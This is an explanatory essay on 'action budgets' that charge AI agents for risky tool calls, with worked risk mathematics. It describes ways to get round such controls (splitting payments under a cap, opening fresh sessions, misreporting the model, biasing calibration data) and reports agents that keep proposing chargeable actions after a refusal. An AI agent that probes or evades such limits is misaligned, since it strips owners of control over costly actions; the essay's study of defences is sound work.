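# Setting action budgets for AI agents when harms are heavy-tailed and do not add up

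## What an action budget is, and the terms needed to set one

An action budget is a limit on the total risk an AI agent may take during one task. Before the agent does something with consequences in the outside world, such as paying an invoice or deleting a file, a separate program subtracts a charge from the agent's allowance. When the allowance runs out, the program stops the agent or passes the decision to a person. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) develops the idea from insurance, where a company holds money in reserve against the losses it has agreed to cover. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) derives it from operating systems, which ration memory and processor time among programs.

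The simplest action budget gives each type of action a fixed charge and adds up the charges. The total is easy to track, but it is hard to choose charges and an allowance that have a known relation to the money the owner could lose.

### Agents, runs and actions

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with a set of tools, which are functions it can call to look things up or take actions. *Running agents* describes the loop in OpenAI's software. The program sends the task to the model. If the model returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a finished answer.

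A run is one task that one agent carries out, from start to stop. It can involve hundreds of model calls, most of which change nothing outside the conversation.

An action is a tool call that changes something outside the agent. Chen's examples are altering a database, issuing a refund, releasing a payment, sending a legal email and booking a flight. Reading a file and reasoning are not actions. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction. It prices tool calls that have economic, legal or operational consequences, not the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers bill for) used to reach them. A run with 500 tool calls may therefore contain three actions, or none.

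### How a budget differs from a permission

Most agent software already has permissions. In Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, a user can write rules that allow a tool, forbid it, or make the agent ask first. The software checks each tool call against the forbidding rules, then the asking rules, then the allowing rules, and applies the first one that matches. Because the software enforces the rules, nothing the model writes can override them. But the software checks each call separately, so a rule that allows a call once also allows the hundredth identical call.

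Suppose a company lets an agent make any payment of up to $5,000 without approval. The agent can then make a hundred payments of $4,900, totaling $490,000, without breaking a rule. If the company adds a budget of $50,000 and charges each payment at its face value, the first ten payments use $49,000, and the program refuses the eleventh because only $1,000 is left. Chen criticizes ordinary allow-or-deny controls for ignoring this remaining amount. Mohammadi describes the change to budgets as a shift from asking whether an action is allowed to asking how much irreversible exposure remains.

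Permissions are the right tool for ruling out actions an agent should never take. A budget is for actions that are acceptable one at a time and in moderation, which include most of what a company wants an agent to do.

The charge is the amount of budget that an action uses up. When the owner fixes charges in advance for each type of action, they are often called risk points. The ledger is the running account of charges, kept where the agent cannot alter it. The tolerance is the real loss that the owner is willing to bear. Budget and tolerance can both be stated in dollars, but a budget of $50,000 in charges limits the company's losses to $50,000 only if the charges are at least as large as the losses.

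### What current products limit

Several products on the market in late 2026 offer something called a budget. Nearly all of them limit computing.

Some budgets limit the number of steps in a run. OpenAI's software stops a run with an error once it passes a maximum number of turns, and Claude Code has a similar setting. Other budgets limit tokens. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens so that it can wrap up in time. Anthropic calls this a soft hint, and the model may exceed it. A third group limits the dollars spent on model calls. Claude Code can stop a run when Anthropic's estimate of that spending reaches a chosen figure. Microsoft, presenting a cost-control system called TokenOps, notes that the common gateways LiteLLM, Portkey and Cloudflare attach their dollar caps to units such as a user, a team or an access key, so they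 cannot tell which run spent the money. TokenOps keeps a single account for the whole run. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* also aims to control spending, and recommends limits per cycle, per task and per day, with automatic cutoffs.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents the kind of overspending these caps are meant to prevent. It catalogues 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026 in the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects, along with 47 related entries such as requests for a missing cap. The largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, is the retry loop, in which a step fails and the agent keeps trying again because nothing stops it. Other groups include spending that the operator had no way to see, and conversations that get longer and more expensive with every step. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days. Khan found no case in which anybody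 prevented an overrun before at least one user had paid for it.

The sums are mostly modest, and the largest loss in the catalogue is about $2,150. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a similar case from a single weekend, which the chief executive found "pretty annoying". Khan searched for projects and issues with words like "runaway" and "infinite loop", so the catalogue shows that overruns keep happening in unrelated projects, but not how common they are. A private company that lost far more would also have had little reason to post about it.

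A dollar cap works better than a step limit against this kind of failure. When Khan replayed one of the retry loops under a cap of about half a cent, step limits let spending reach as much as fourteen times the cap, because one step can cost far more than another. Dollar caps checked after each call let through one call too many. In Microsoft's own trial of TokenOps, 27 runs cost an average of 1.4 cents each, compared with 6.8 cents with no control, and more of them finished within the cap.

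None of this is a good measure of harm, because the amount of compute an action uses has almost nothing to do with the damage it can cause. A payment instruction takes roughly the same number of tokens whether the amount is $50 or $50,000. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, demonstrates a dollar cap from Anthropic on an agent that writes a market report. The session hits its ten-cent cap after eleven tool calls, ten of them web searches, and with a higher cap it finishes at $1.83. All of that money went on reading and on writing a file in the agent's own workspace, neither of which counts as an action under the definition above. Counting calls is no better. Mohammadi compares a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract, which might each take one tool call but leave very different losses after every refund and cancellation clause has been applied.

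In Avilla's example, the session stopped at $0.12, two cents over its cap, because the platform checks the total between model requests and lets the request that exceeds the cap finish. Two cents is negligible, but if the cap were on harm, the action that exceeded it might be a payment to the wrong account, which could be the entire loss. An action budget therefore has to be checked before each action.

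AWS's *Create a payment session* describes a service that comes closer to an action budget, because it limits something in the outside world. The service caps the money an agent can pay out, at $100 in the example, and sets an expiry time. It refuses further payments once the agent reaches either limit. But the cap counts a payment to a thief the same as an equal payment to a supplier, and it doesn't cover deletions or sent messages.

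Sometimes an agent runs up a computing bill and causes a real loss at the same time. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells, at third hand, a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report in which an agent reconciling a financial firm's accounts met a corrupted entry, looped for most of an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. A spending cap would have shortened the loop. The account gives a dollar figure for the computing but not for the disruption, which an action budget would have had to estimate.

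### An accounts-payable agent

An invented example will carry the arithmetic from here on. A company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Each run contains 100 actions, and the company makes 200 runs a day, so the agents take 20,000 actions daily. The chance that one action loses more than x dollars is

P(loss > x) = 0.001 × (1000/x)^1.5, for x of at least 1,000.

Otherwise the action loses nothing. Setting x to 1,000 gives the chance of any loss, one in a thousand. For now, the formula puts no upper limit on the loss from a single action.

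When an action loses money, the average loss is $3,000. (For a formula of this shape, the average is the smallest loss, $1,000, times 1.5/(1.5 − 1), which is 3.) Only one action in a thousand loses money, so the mean loss is $3 per action, $300 per run and $60,000 per day. These hypothetical figures describe a process that works 99.9% of the time and occasionally goes badly wrong.

| One action loses more than | Chance per action | How often, at 20,000 actions a day |
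|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 times a day |
| $10,000 | 1 in 31,600 | every day and a half |
| $100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | every 50 days |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 31.6 million | every 4.3 years |

### Words for rare, large losses

The *tail* of a loss distribution is the part that covers the largest and rarest losses. The table above describes a tail by giving the chance of a loss above each threshold.

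The *tail index* is the exponent in the formula, here 1.5. It sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. With an index of 1.5, a loss ten times as large is about 32 times as rare (10 to the power 1.5), while with an index of 3 it would be 1,000 times as rare. A smaller index therefore makes very large losses more likely. At 1 or below, the mean is infinite, and no amount of past data will produce a stable average. Above 1 and up to 2, the mean is finite but the variance, the usual measure of spread, is infinite. The accounts-payable agent is in this range. Its true average loss is $3, but an average computed from the company's records will drift for a long time and then jump when a large loss occurs.

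A distribution has a *heavy tail* when its extreme values are so likely that the largest loss can dominate the total. Formally, the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, which falls by the same proportion with each extra dollar of loss. The company's losses are heavy-tailed and average $3,000, and one exceeds $100,000 every 50 days. If they had the same frequency and average but followed an exponential curve, a loss that large would occur about once in 40 billion years. Someone who knew only the frequency and the average could not tell which distribution the losses followed.

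*Value at risk* is the loss that an action, a run or a company exceeds only with a stated small probability. For one action of the accounts-payable agent, the value at risk at one in 10,000 is about $4,640. Mohammadi bases charges on this measure. In Mohammadi's simulation of a purchasing fleet, a $10,000 order carries a charge of $5,200 because the loss after recovery stays below that amount 95% of the time. The average loss is $2,500.

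The choice of probability matters a lot. At the same 95% level, the charge for each of the accounts-payable agent's actions would be zero, because 99.9% of them cause no loss. The agent could then pay invoices indefinitely without using any of its budget.

*Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. In the worst one in 10,000 actions, the agent loses about $13,900 on average, three times the value at risk at that level. Value at risk is only the threshold where those worst cases begin, while expected shortfall also depends on how large the losses beyond it are. If every loss above $4,640 became ten times as large, expected shortfall would rise tenfold, but value at risk would not change.

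*Dependence* means that one loss changes the chance of another. Suppose two agents each have a 1% chance of paying a fraudulent invoice today. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both pay is 0.01%, or one day in 10,000. If both rely on the same supplier list and only a false entry in it can fool them, they fail on the same days, and the chance that both pay is 1%. The average loss is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to detect dependence.

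### Three ways a simple sum can mislead

The most obvious budget for the accounts-payable agent counts each action at its mean loss of $3 and allows 100 actions per run, for a total of $300.

One huge loss can far exceed that total. No run loses exactly $300, because about 90% of runs lose nothing and the rest lose at least $1,000, the smallest possible loss. A tenth of the $3 mean, or 30 cents, comes from losses above $100,000, which only one action in a million produces. A company that tested the agent for a week would probably see none of these losses, underestimate the mean, and set its charges too low. The same pattern occurs outside payments, where companies have already lost whole databases to a single command.

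Actions can also interact. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, and paying a genuine invoice is part of the agent's job. But if the new details belong to a fraudster, paying that supplier's next invoice sends the company's money to the fraudster. The sum of fixed charges is the same whether the two actions involve the same supplier or different ones, although the combination is dangerous only when the supplier is the same.

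Finally, agents can fail together. Suppose a corrupted supplier table misdirects one $5,000 payment in each of the day's 200 runs. The company loses $1 million, but the account for any single run shows a loss of only $5,000. Mohammadi simulated fifty purchasing agents that all reacted to the same price alert. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company tolerated $250,000 of exposure over a trading day. Every order stayed within its limit, but the fleet's total exposure exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 repetitions, averaging 2.4 times that amount.

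## How a budget that adds up charges works

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a budget for military agents in which each action has a fixed charge, from 0 for a fully reversible action to 1 for an irreversible one, such as transmitting an authorization to release a weapon. A commander sets the budget for each mission. When the running total of charges reaches the budget, the agent pauses until a person re-authorizes it. In the paper's invented scenario, each of eight surveillance drones has a budget of 5.0, and the group has a joint limit of 25.0.

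The scores have no unit. A total of 5.0 could mean five weapons releases or fifty small maneuvers at 0.1 each, and the design provides no way to convert either into expected damage. No action can score more than 1, however large its consequences. The agent pauses only after the total has reached the limit, so a drone at 4.9 can still carry out an action that scores 1.

The Actuarial Action Interface, which Chen published in May 2026, is the most fully specified alternative. It derives each action's charge from the losses the action could cause and checks the charge before the action happens. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*.

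The Interface is an ordinary program between the agent and its tools. The language model has no passwords for the database or the payment system. It can only send proposals to the program, which decides what to do with each one. The program follows fixed rules, so the same proposal in the same circumstances always gets the same answer, and it never uses a language model to interpret an unclear request.

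### Seven classes of action

The program first sorts each proposed action into one of seven classes, based on whether the action commits the company to an outside party, whether it moves money and how much, whether it changes stored data, and whether the company could undo the change. If an action fits several rows of this table, the highest matching row applies.

| Class | Examples | Safe default |
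|---|---|---|
| External commitment | Sending an email, booking a flight | Pass the request to a person |
| Large payment | A refund above a fixed cap | Draft it for human approval |
| Small payment | A coupon within the cap | The action itself |
| Destructive change | Deleting a database table | Log the proposal |
| Reversible change | Editing a record whose old value is recoverable | Show the edit without applying it |
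| Addition | Adding a record or an internal note | The action itself |
| Reading | Looking up an order | The action itself |

The safe default is what the program does when the budget cannot cover the proposed action. In four classes it is a weaker step that keeps a record of what the agent wanted to do. In the other three it is the action itself, so those actions are free and the program always lets them through. (Reading has a separate allowance, for privacy reasons.)

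The class determines the safe default but not the charge, so a $5,000 refund and a $50,000 refund can be in the same class and have very different charges. The cap that separates small payments from large ones doesn't change with the size of the budget. If it rose with the budget, a company could exempt large payments from charges by giving its agent a bigger budget.

For the accounts-payable agent, changing a supplier's bank details counts as a reversible change, so the safe default is to display the edit without making it. Paying an invoice above the cap counts as a large payment. If the agent notifies the supplier in the same step, the payment counts as an external commitment instead, because Chen regards obligations to outsiders as the hardest to insure. Adding a new supplier incurs no charge against the budget, even if the supplier is fraudulent.

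The program has to classify an action by its effect, not by the name of the tool. In one test, Chen sent a command to delete a database table through a general-purpose database tool. A naive version of the program misclassified it as an external commitment, charged 230 units and ran it on a budget of 500. When the deletion is classified correctly, the charge is 1,000 units and the program blocks it. Chen's fix parses such commands before classifying them, but so far it handles only the command patterns in the test.

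### What the charge measures

The charge for an action is the risk it adds compared with its safe default:

charge = risk(acting) − risk(safe default)

If the difference is negative, the charge is zero. An action that reduces risk therefore neither uses up the budget nor adds to it.

"Risk" here is a single number calculated from all the losses that could follow. The standard choice in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* is the entropic risk measure:

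risk(L) = (1/γ) × ln E[exp(γL)]

L is the loss, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a positive number that the owner chooses. The formula takes the exponential of each possible loss, averages the results, and converts the average back to dollars with a logarithm. Because exponentials grow quickly, rare large losses count for much more than they do in an ordinary average.

Suppose a $5,000 invoice has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, in which case paying it loses the company the full amount, while saving the payment as a draft carries no risk. The average loss from paying is $50, and with γ at 1/10,000, the charge is $65. For a $50,000 invoice with the same 1% chance of fraud, the charge is about $9,060, so a payment ten times as large has a charge 140 times as large. Raising γ to 1/1,000 increases the charge for the $5,000 invoice from $65 to $906.

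Suppose that leaving the $5,000 invoice as a draft is certain to cost a $40 late fee. The safe default then has a risk of $40, so the charge for paying falls from $65 to $25. The budget covers only the risk the agent adds beyond that of the safe default.

With this example's loss formula, the entropic measure would give each of the accounts-payable agent's actions an infinite charge, so no budget would allow even one. The formula has no upper limit, and the exponential of the loss grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the average inside the logarithm is infinite for every γ. To use this measure, the company would first have to limit how much a single action can lose.

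The proofs require a time-consistent risk measure, meaning that if one plan is sure to look no riskier than another tomorrow, it must look no riskier today. The entropic measure meets this requirement. Expected shortfall may seem a more natural choice because it is finite for this agent, but it can violate the requirement when recalculated at every step, so a plan that looks safer now may be certain to look more dangerous one step later.

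Besides the risk measure and the safe default, the charge depends on what the agent is assumed to do afterwards, which models of the environment are used, and which actions are counted together. Someone has to make all these choices in advance. The contract fixes the safe default beforehand because a company that could choose it after seeing the charge would pick a risky one to make the difference smaller.

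In practice, nobody knows the exact distribution of losses, so the program estimates the charge, for example from simulations or past records, and adds a safety margin based on how far off earlier estimates were. The ledger subtracts this higher figure. The *true charge* is the exact difference in risk, which nobody observes.

### Quote, bind and commit

The Interface handles each proposal in three steps. In the first, the *quote*, the program puts the proposal into a standard form, checks that the action is possible, looks up the safe default and calculates the charge. This step doesn't change the budget or anything outside the program.

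In the *bind* step, the program compares the charge with the remaining budget. If the charge fits, the program subtracts it and issues a signed token that authorizes this one action. Otherwise, the program carries out the safe default or asks a person. The program checks and subtracts in a single operation, so two agents that share a budget cannot both spend the last $100.

In the *commit* step, the tool runs the action only if the token is still valid. The token records the data behind the quote, so if someone has since edited the supplier's bank details, the token becomes invalid and the program has to quote again. This does not protect against an attacker who steals the password to the payment system and bypasses the program, a case that Chen excludes.

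The rule for the budget is short:

Execute only if charge ≤ remaining budget. Then: new remaining budget = remaining budget − charge.

With a budget of $1,000, an action charged at $400 leaves $600, and a second at $500 leaves $100. The program blocks a third at $150 and substitutes its safe default. A fourth at $80 fits, leaving $20. The actions the agent can take therefore depend on the order in which it proposes them.

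The ledger subtracts the charge for a payment and does not adjust it afterwards, whether the payment goes well or badly. An agent that has just lost $5,000 on a payment charged at $65 can therefore still use the rest of its budget. A company that wants the agent to stop after a loss needs a separate rule.

Other designs track the budget differently. Mohammadi's can keep one balance for a whole fleet of agents. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, check each step against the remaining budget using a figure weighted toward the worst outcomes, but subtract only the cost they score for the step itself. Suppose the budget is 100, and each step has a weighted figure of 90 and a scored cost of 1. Their rule allows eleven such steps, while Chen's rule allows one if each step is charged at 90.

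When the model's output is too garbled to be a valid tool call, the Interface finds up to five valid actions that the model could plausibly have meant and records the highest charge among them. If it finds none, it logs the failure separately and does not count it as a successful refusal. Ignoring these failures would make an unreliable model look safe.

### What the budget guarantees

The program never approves a charge larger than the remaining budget, so the charges it subtracts can never total more than the starting budget. That is simple arithmetic. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* extends it to the true charges. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the program's estimates is too low. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

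sum of true charges for executed actions ≤ starting budget.

The guarantee limits risk, not the amount of money lost. In the invoice example, a budget of $65 is just enough for the $5,000 payment. One time in a hundred, the company loses the $5,000, but the guarantee still holds because the true charge is $65 whether or not the money is lost.

A separate guarantee in *Insuring Every Action* does limit money lost. It has two conditions. The first is that each charge is large enough to cover the loss from its action, except with a small probability α_s, where s numbers the step:

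P(loss at step s ≤ charge at step s, given everything that has happened so far) ≥ 1 − α_s

The second is that these error probabilities add up to no more than a chosen total, α. If both hold, then

P(at every point in the run, total loss so far ≤ total charges so far) ≥ 1 − α.

Since the charges cannot exceed the starting budget, the total loss also stays within that budget, with the same probability. "Loss" here means loss beyond what the safe defaults would have caused.

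If no loss exceeds its charge, the total loss cannot exceed the total of the charges. The chance that at least one loss exceeds its charge is at most the sum of their separate chances of doing so, which is at most α. This is true even if the losses are related. The total loss therefore exceeds the total of the charges with probability at most α.

Dividing α among the steps is known as alpha-spending. It treats the permitted chance of error as a second budget, which the run uses up. Chen divides α equally, so each of the T steps gets α/T. The owner has to set T in advance, because none of α is left for any steps after that.

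Suppose the owner of the accounts-payable agent accepts a 1% chance that losses exceed the budget. With 100 actions per run, each action gets an error probability of one in 10,000. The charge for each action must then be at least the value at risk at that level, about $4,640. The run therefore needs a budget of about $464,000 to complete all its actions, although it loses only $300 on average.

If the owner accepts a 10% chance instead, each action's share of that chance is one in 1,000, and the value at risk falls to zero, as it did at the 95% level. The guarantee is then only that the run has at least a 90% chance of losing nothing.

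The two guarantees can require very different charges for the same action. For the $5,000 invoice, a $70 charge meets the condition for limiting risk because it is above the true charge of $65, but it does not cover the loss in the 1% of cases where the invoice is fraudulent. If the error probability for this step is half a percent, the charge has to be the full $5,000.

The condition on losses is hard to meet because it must hold for each action given everything that came before it. A charge that covers 99.9% of ordinary payments may cover far fewer of the payments made just after a change of bank details. The usual way of setting the safety margin also assumes that future actions resemble past ones, which fails if the agent responds to the charges, for instance by favoring actions that the program charges too little for. Chen leaves a direct test of the condition on held-out data to a later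 version of the software, so the proof of the limit on losses is valid but rests on an assumption that has not yet been tested.

Neither guarantee implies that an agent with a budget will produce better results than one without. Some actions have no safer substitute, and refusing them may only leave the work undone.

### Why splitting a payment saves nothing

If small payments carry no charge, an agent can avoid the charge on a large payment by splitting it into small ones. In Chen's own tests, the program refused a $500 refund because its charge of 675 units exceeded the budget of 500. But the program allowed ten $50 coupons, which also total $500, without any charge because each was within the cap for small payments.

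The solution is to base the charge on the running total. Let E be the exposure so far, such as the dollars refunded to one customer this month. Choose a function Φ(E) that starts at zero and never decreases, and charge each action the amount by which it raises Φ. An action that takes exposure from E₀ to E₁ costs Φ(E₁) − Φ(E₀). For n actions, the total is

[Φ(E₁) − Φ(E₀)] + [Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁)] + … + [Φ(Eₙ) − Φ(Eₙ₋₁)] = Φ(Eₙ) − Φ(E₀).

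Every middle term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the middle terms cancel, as in any telescoping sum. The total depends only on the starting and final exposure, not on the number of pieces.

For refunds, Chen uses a function that is zero up to $50 and then rises by 1.5 units per dollar. A single $500 refund uses 1.5 × 450, or 675 units. With ten $50 coupons, the first uses no units and the other nine use 75 each, which also adds up to 675.

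Equal totals do not fully solve the problem. On a budget of 500, the agent could still issue seven of the ten coupons, worth $350, before the program stopped it, whereas the program would have refused a single $500 refund. Chen therefore adds a rule that the program must approve a divided payment as a whole before any part of it goes out. The charges for the ten coupons total 675, so the program refuses them all.

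The result also assumes that past actions affect the risk of the next one only through the running total. Outside circumstances may also affect that risk, provided that splitting cannot reset them. A change to a supplier's bank details breaks this assumption. If the charge does not reflect this, an attacker can order the actions so that the total charge is too low.

### How a second account defeats the rule

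The running total covers a defined group of actions, which Chen calls an underwriting boundary. The group might be all refunds by one company to one customer in a month. The proof applies only inside the boundary, and an operator who can open a new boundary can restart the total from zero.

Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, works through an example in which each account pays nothing on its first $100 of refunds and 50 cents per dollar after that. Refunding $200 through one account costs $50. Refunding $100 through each of two accounts costs nothing. On a larger scale:

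| How the operator refunds $1,000 | Total charge |
|---|---|
| One account | $450 |
| Ten new sessions, $100 each | $0 |
| Any number of sessions, charged on the combined total | $500 |

The saving arises because the first $100 in every new session is free. Charging 50 cents on every dollar would remove that saving. But if each session also had its own budget, opening a second session would still double what the agent could do.

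The last row shows Chen's remedy. The contract adds up the exposure of all accounts and sessions under common control and charges 50 cents on every dollar of the total, with no free amount. The charge is then $500 no matter how the operator divides the refunds.

This works only if someone can tell which accounts belong together, which the proof assumes. A company can usually identify its own agents' sessions, but an insurer would have a harder time linking subsidiaries, related companies, or agents acting through other agents.

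### Operators who want lower charges

The operator is the company that deploys the agent. If it sets a budget for its own protection, it has little reason to cheat. Under an insurance contract, however, it pays the charges to someone else and gains by reducing them. Chen considers five ways it could do so: splitting payments, opening new sessions, choosing a convenient safe default later, using a model that produces invalid tool calls, and lying about which model is in use. Charging on the running total deals with split payments, combining accounts deals with new sessions, and fixing the safe default in advance prevents the operator from choosing it later.

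An invalid tool call fails before the program calculates a charge. If the contract treats the call as safe and charges nothing, an unreliable model can be cheaper to run than a reliable one. In Chen's example, a successful step is worth $1,350 to the operator and has an average charge of about $7,130, while a failed step costs $500 in lost work. The operator loses about $5,780 per step with the reliable model and only $500 with a model that always fails. A fee of about $5,280 for each failed call removes the failing model's advantage.

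The model that always fails is based on a pilot in which Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid calls in all six runs. In a larger trial it failed about 36% of the time, and at that rate it would lose about $3,900 per step, still less than the reliable model. But an operator facing these charges would do better not to use an agent at all. The charges are about five times the typical loss from a destructive action, and charges closer to that loss would weaken the incentive to prefer a broken model.

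To discourage lying about the model, the contract needs a penalty of at least

gain from lying / probability of detection.

Suppose an operator is charged $500 because it claims to use a reliable model, but it uses a less reliable one and should have been charged $700. It saves $200 by lying. If the insurer detects the lie 30% of the time, the penalty has to be at least $667 to cancel that gain on average. If the insurer detects it 3% of the time, the penalty has to be ten times as large, and if the insurer can never detect it, no penalty is large enough.

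Chen proves that, with all these rules in place, honesty is at least as profitable for the operator as any combination of the five tactics. The proof assumes that the insurer has some chance of detecting each profitable lie and that the operator either keeps the same model for the whole contract or reports any change.

Agents can also test the limits without encouragement from the operator. Chen ran three models on two database tasks with a budget too small for the dangerous action. After the program first refused an action, the models proposed an average of 1.0 to 2.4 more chargeable actions, depending on the model and the task. Each combination had only five runs, and the model that persisted most on one task persisted least on the other. The program blocked the harmful action every time, but repeated attempts would give an agent more chances to find a harmful action whose charge was too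 low.

A sixth tactic is still possible. The safety margin in each charge comes from data on past actions, and an operator who supplies that data could select harmless cases, which would make every later charge too low. Chen suggests that the contract require a separate audit sample, but has not proved that this would work.

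## When the sum of charges bounds the loss and when it does not

The ledger keeps the total charges in a run within the budget. Whether the losses also stay within the budget depends on what each charge measures. If the charges are average losses, their sum is the average loss of the run. If they are values at risk, their sum can be far more or far less than the run is likely to lose.

Suppose two actions each have an independent 4% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise lose nothing. The table compares four possible charges.

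| What the charge measures | One action | Sum of both charges | Both actions, measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $40,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Chance of losing $1 million or more | 4% | 8% | 7.84% |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | $800,000 | $1.6 million | $1.03 million |
| Value at risk at 95% | $0 | $0 | $1 million |

With the first three charges, the sum is at least as high as the figure for the pair. With value at risk, the program would charge nothing for the two actions, even though the pair's value at risk is $1 million.

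### Average losses

The average total loss equals the sum of the average losses, as long as those averages are finite. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which presents a method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy, notes that the losses need not be independent. The accounts-payable agent loses $300 per run on average whether its mistakes are unrelated or all come from one corrupted table.

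The sum is too high if two charges cover the same loss. Suppose the agent approves a $5,000 invoice and then pays it, and the invoice has a 1% chance of being fraudulent. If each action carries a $50 charge for that fraud, the total is $100, but the average loss is $50.

Charging each action its average loss also works when the agent chooses actions based on what has happened so far. If each charge is the correct average given the history of the run, the average loss of the run cannot exceed the budget.

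An average says little about how bad a run can get, but it does set a limit. If more than one run in 10,000 lost $3 million, those runs alone would push the average above $300. This is Markov's inequality:

P(total loss ≥ B) ≤ average total loss / B

Any agent that loses $300 per run on average therefore has at most a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding a $3 million budget in a given run. The actual chance can be much lower. If the accounts-payable agent's losses are independent, it loses more than $3 million in about one run in 1.6 million.

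### Chances of a catastrophe

A budget can count probability instead of money. The owner decides what counts as a catastrophe, charges each action the probability that it causes one, and stops the run when the total reaches the highest probability the owner will accept.

By the union bound, the chance of at least one catastrophe is never more than the sum of the separate chances, however the losses are related. The proof of Chen's limit on money lost also uses this bound. Srivastava gives the example of two safety controls that fail 10% and 20% of the time. The chance that both fail is between zero and 10%, so the chance that at least one fails is at least 20% and at most 30%, which is the sum of the two failure rates.

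Suppose the company calls any loss above $100,000 a catastrophe. Each action of the accounts-payable agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, so the charges add up to one in 10,000 for a run of 100 actions and 2% for a day's 20,000 actions. If the losses are independent, the true chance of at least one catastrophe that day is 1.98%. The sum is almost exact when catastrophes are rare and unrelated, but it is too high when one event would cause many of them at once.

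This charge is the same however far a loss exceeds the threshold, so a loss of $10 million counts the same as one of $100,001. It also does not count smaller losses that together exceed the threshold. Three losses of $40,000 in one run total more than $100,000, but none of them is a catastrophe by this definition.

It is also hard to show by testing that a chance is this small. Srivastava calculates that it takes 2,995 independent trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below one in 1,000. By the same formula, it takes about three million such trials to show that the rate is below one in a million.

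### Values at risk can add up to too little

In the two-action example, each action has a 96% chance of losing nothing, so its value at risk at the 95% level is zero. The chance that neither action loses anything is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, which is below 95%, so the pair's value at risk is $1 million.

With these charges, an agent could take a hundred such actions on a budget of zero. It would lose $4 million on average and have a 98% chance of losing something.

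Imamura and Kato (2025), in *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)*, give the general condition for two independent actions that either lose a fixed amount or lose nothing. If their chances of loss are p and q, the charges are too low at level α whenever

(1 − p)(1 − q) ≤ α < 1 − max(p, q).

Each action alone is safe enough to have a value at risk of zero, but the two together are not. Imamura and Kato also prove that, for losses with finite averages, the sum of the values at risk is an upper bound on the value at risk of the total loss at every level only if a larger loss on one action never comes with a smaller loss on another. Unrelated actions with uncertain losses do not meet this condition, so there is always some level at which their charges add up to less than the value at risk of their total loss.

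For the accounts-payable agent, that level is one in 1,000. Every charge is then zero, although the run's own value at risk is about $22,000. If the owner makes the level very slightly stricter, each charge jumps to $1,000 and the total to $100,000. The run's value at risk barely changes, so the total is now more than four times too high.

Adding values at risk is common partly because it is safe for some familiar kinds of loss. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, note that when losses jointly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve of elementary statistics, the sum is an upper bound at any level from 50% up. (This is Yuyu Chen, not the Chen who designed the Actuarial Action Interface.)

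It also works in Mohammadi's simulated purchasing fleet. Under the budget, the fleet's actual exposure averaged about 0.48 times the company's tolerance and never exceeded that tolerance. The average loss on a purchase is just under half its charge, so when the charges add up to the full budget, the actual losses come to about half of it. The fleet's losses are moderate and spread over many purchases, so they average out, whereas the accounts-payable agent's losses are large and too rare to average out within a run.

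Even for the purchasing fleet, according to Mohammadi, the ledger always keeps the charges within the budget but keeps the losses within it only if the charges are accurate and reflect how the losses are related, such as through a shared cause.

### Expected shortfall adds up safely

Expected shortfall fixes this problem. When two actions are taken together, their average total loss in the worst 5% of joint outcomes is the sum of each action's average loss in those outcomes. Neither average can exceed that action's own expected shortfall, which is its average loss in the 5% of outcomes that are worst for it. So the expected shortfall of the pair is at most the sum of the two expected shortfalls, however the losses depend on each other. It equals the sum if the losses always rise and fall together.

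This property is called subadditivity:

risk(L₁ + L₂) ≤ risk(L₁) + risk(L₂)

Subadditivity is one of four conditions that make a risk measure *coherent*. The others are that doubling every loss doubles the risk, that a loss that is never larger than another is no riskier, and that adding a sure loss of $100 adds $100 to the risk. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, credit these conditions to Artzner and colleagues. Value at risk meets all but subadditivity, and expected shortfall meets all four. Emmer and colleagues conclude that expected shortfall is a good measure in practice, although it is harder than value at risk to check against later losses.

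Expected shortfall is never lower than value at risk at the same level, so the sum of expected shortfalls also limits how often the run can exceed its budget. For the accounts-payable agent, each action's expected shortfall in the worst one in 10,000 cases is about $13,900. A budget of $1.39 million for 100 actions therefore keeps the chance of a larger loss to at most one in 10,000, even if the losses are related in a way nobody has noticed.

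The argument requires the average loss to be finite, which for a power-law tail means a tail index above 1. It also assumes that the owner knows in advance which actions the run will contain and how their losses are distributed. An agent that chooses its actions during the run requires a different argument, because expected shortfall is not always time-consistent.

### The exponential charge adds up exactly for independent losses

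The entropic measure, (1/γ) × ln E[exp(γL)], is known in insurance as the exponential premium. If two losses are independent, the average of exp(γ(L₁ + L₂)) is the average of exp(γL₁) times the average of exp(γL₂). The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the risk of the pair is the sum of the two risks. No other charge considered here both responds to large losses and adds up exactly for independent actions.

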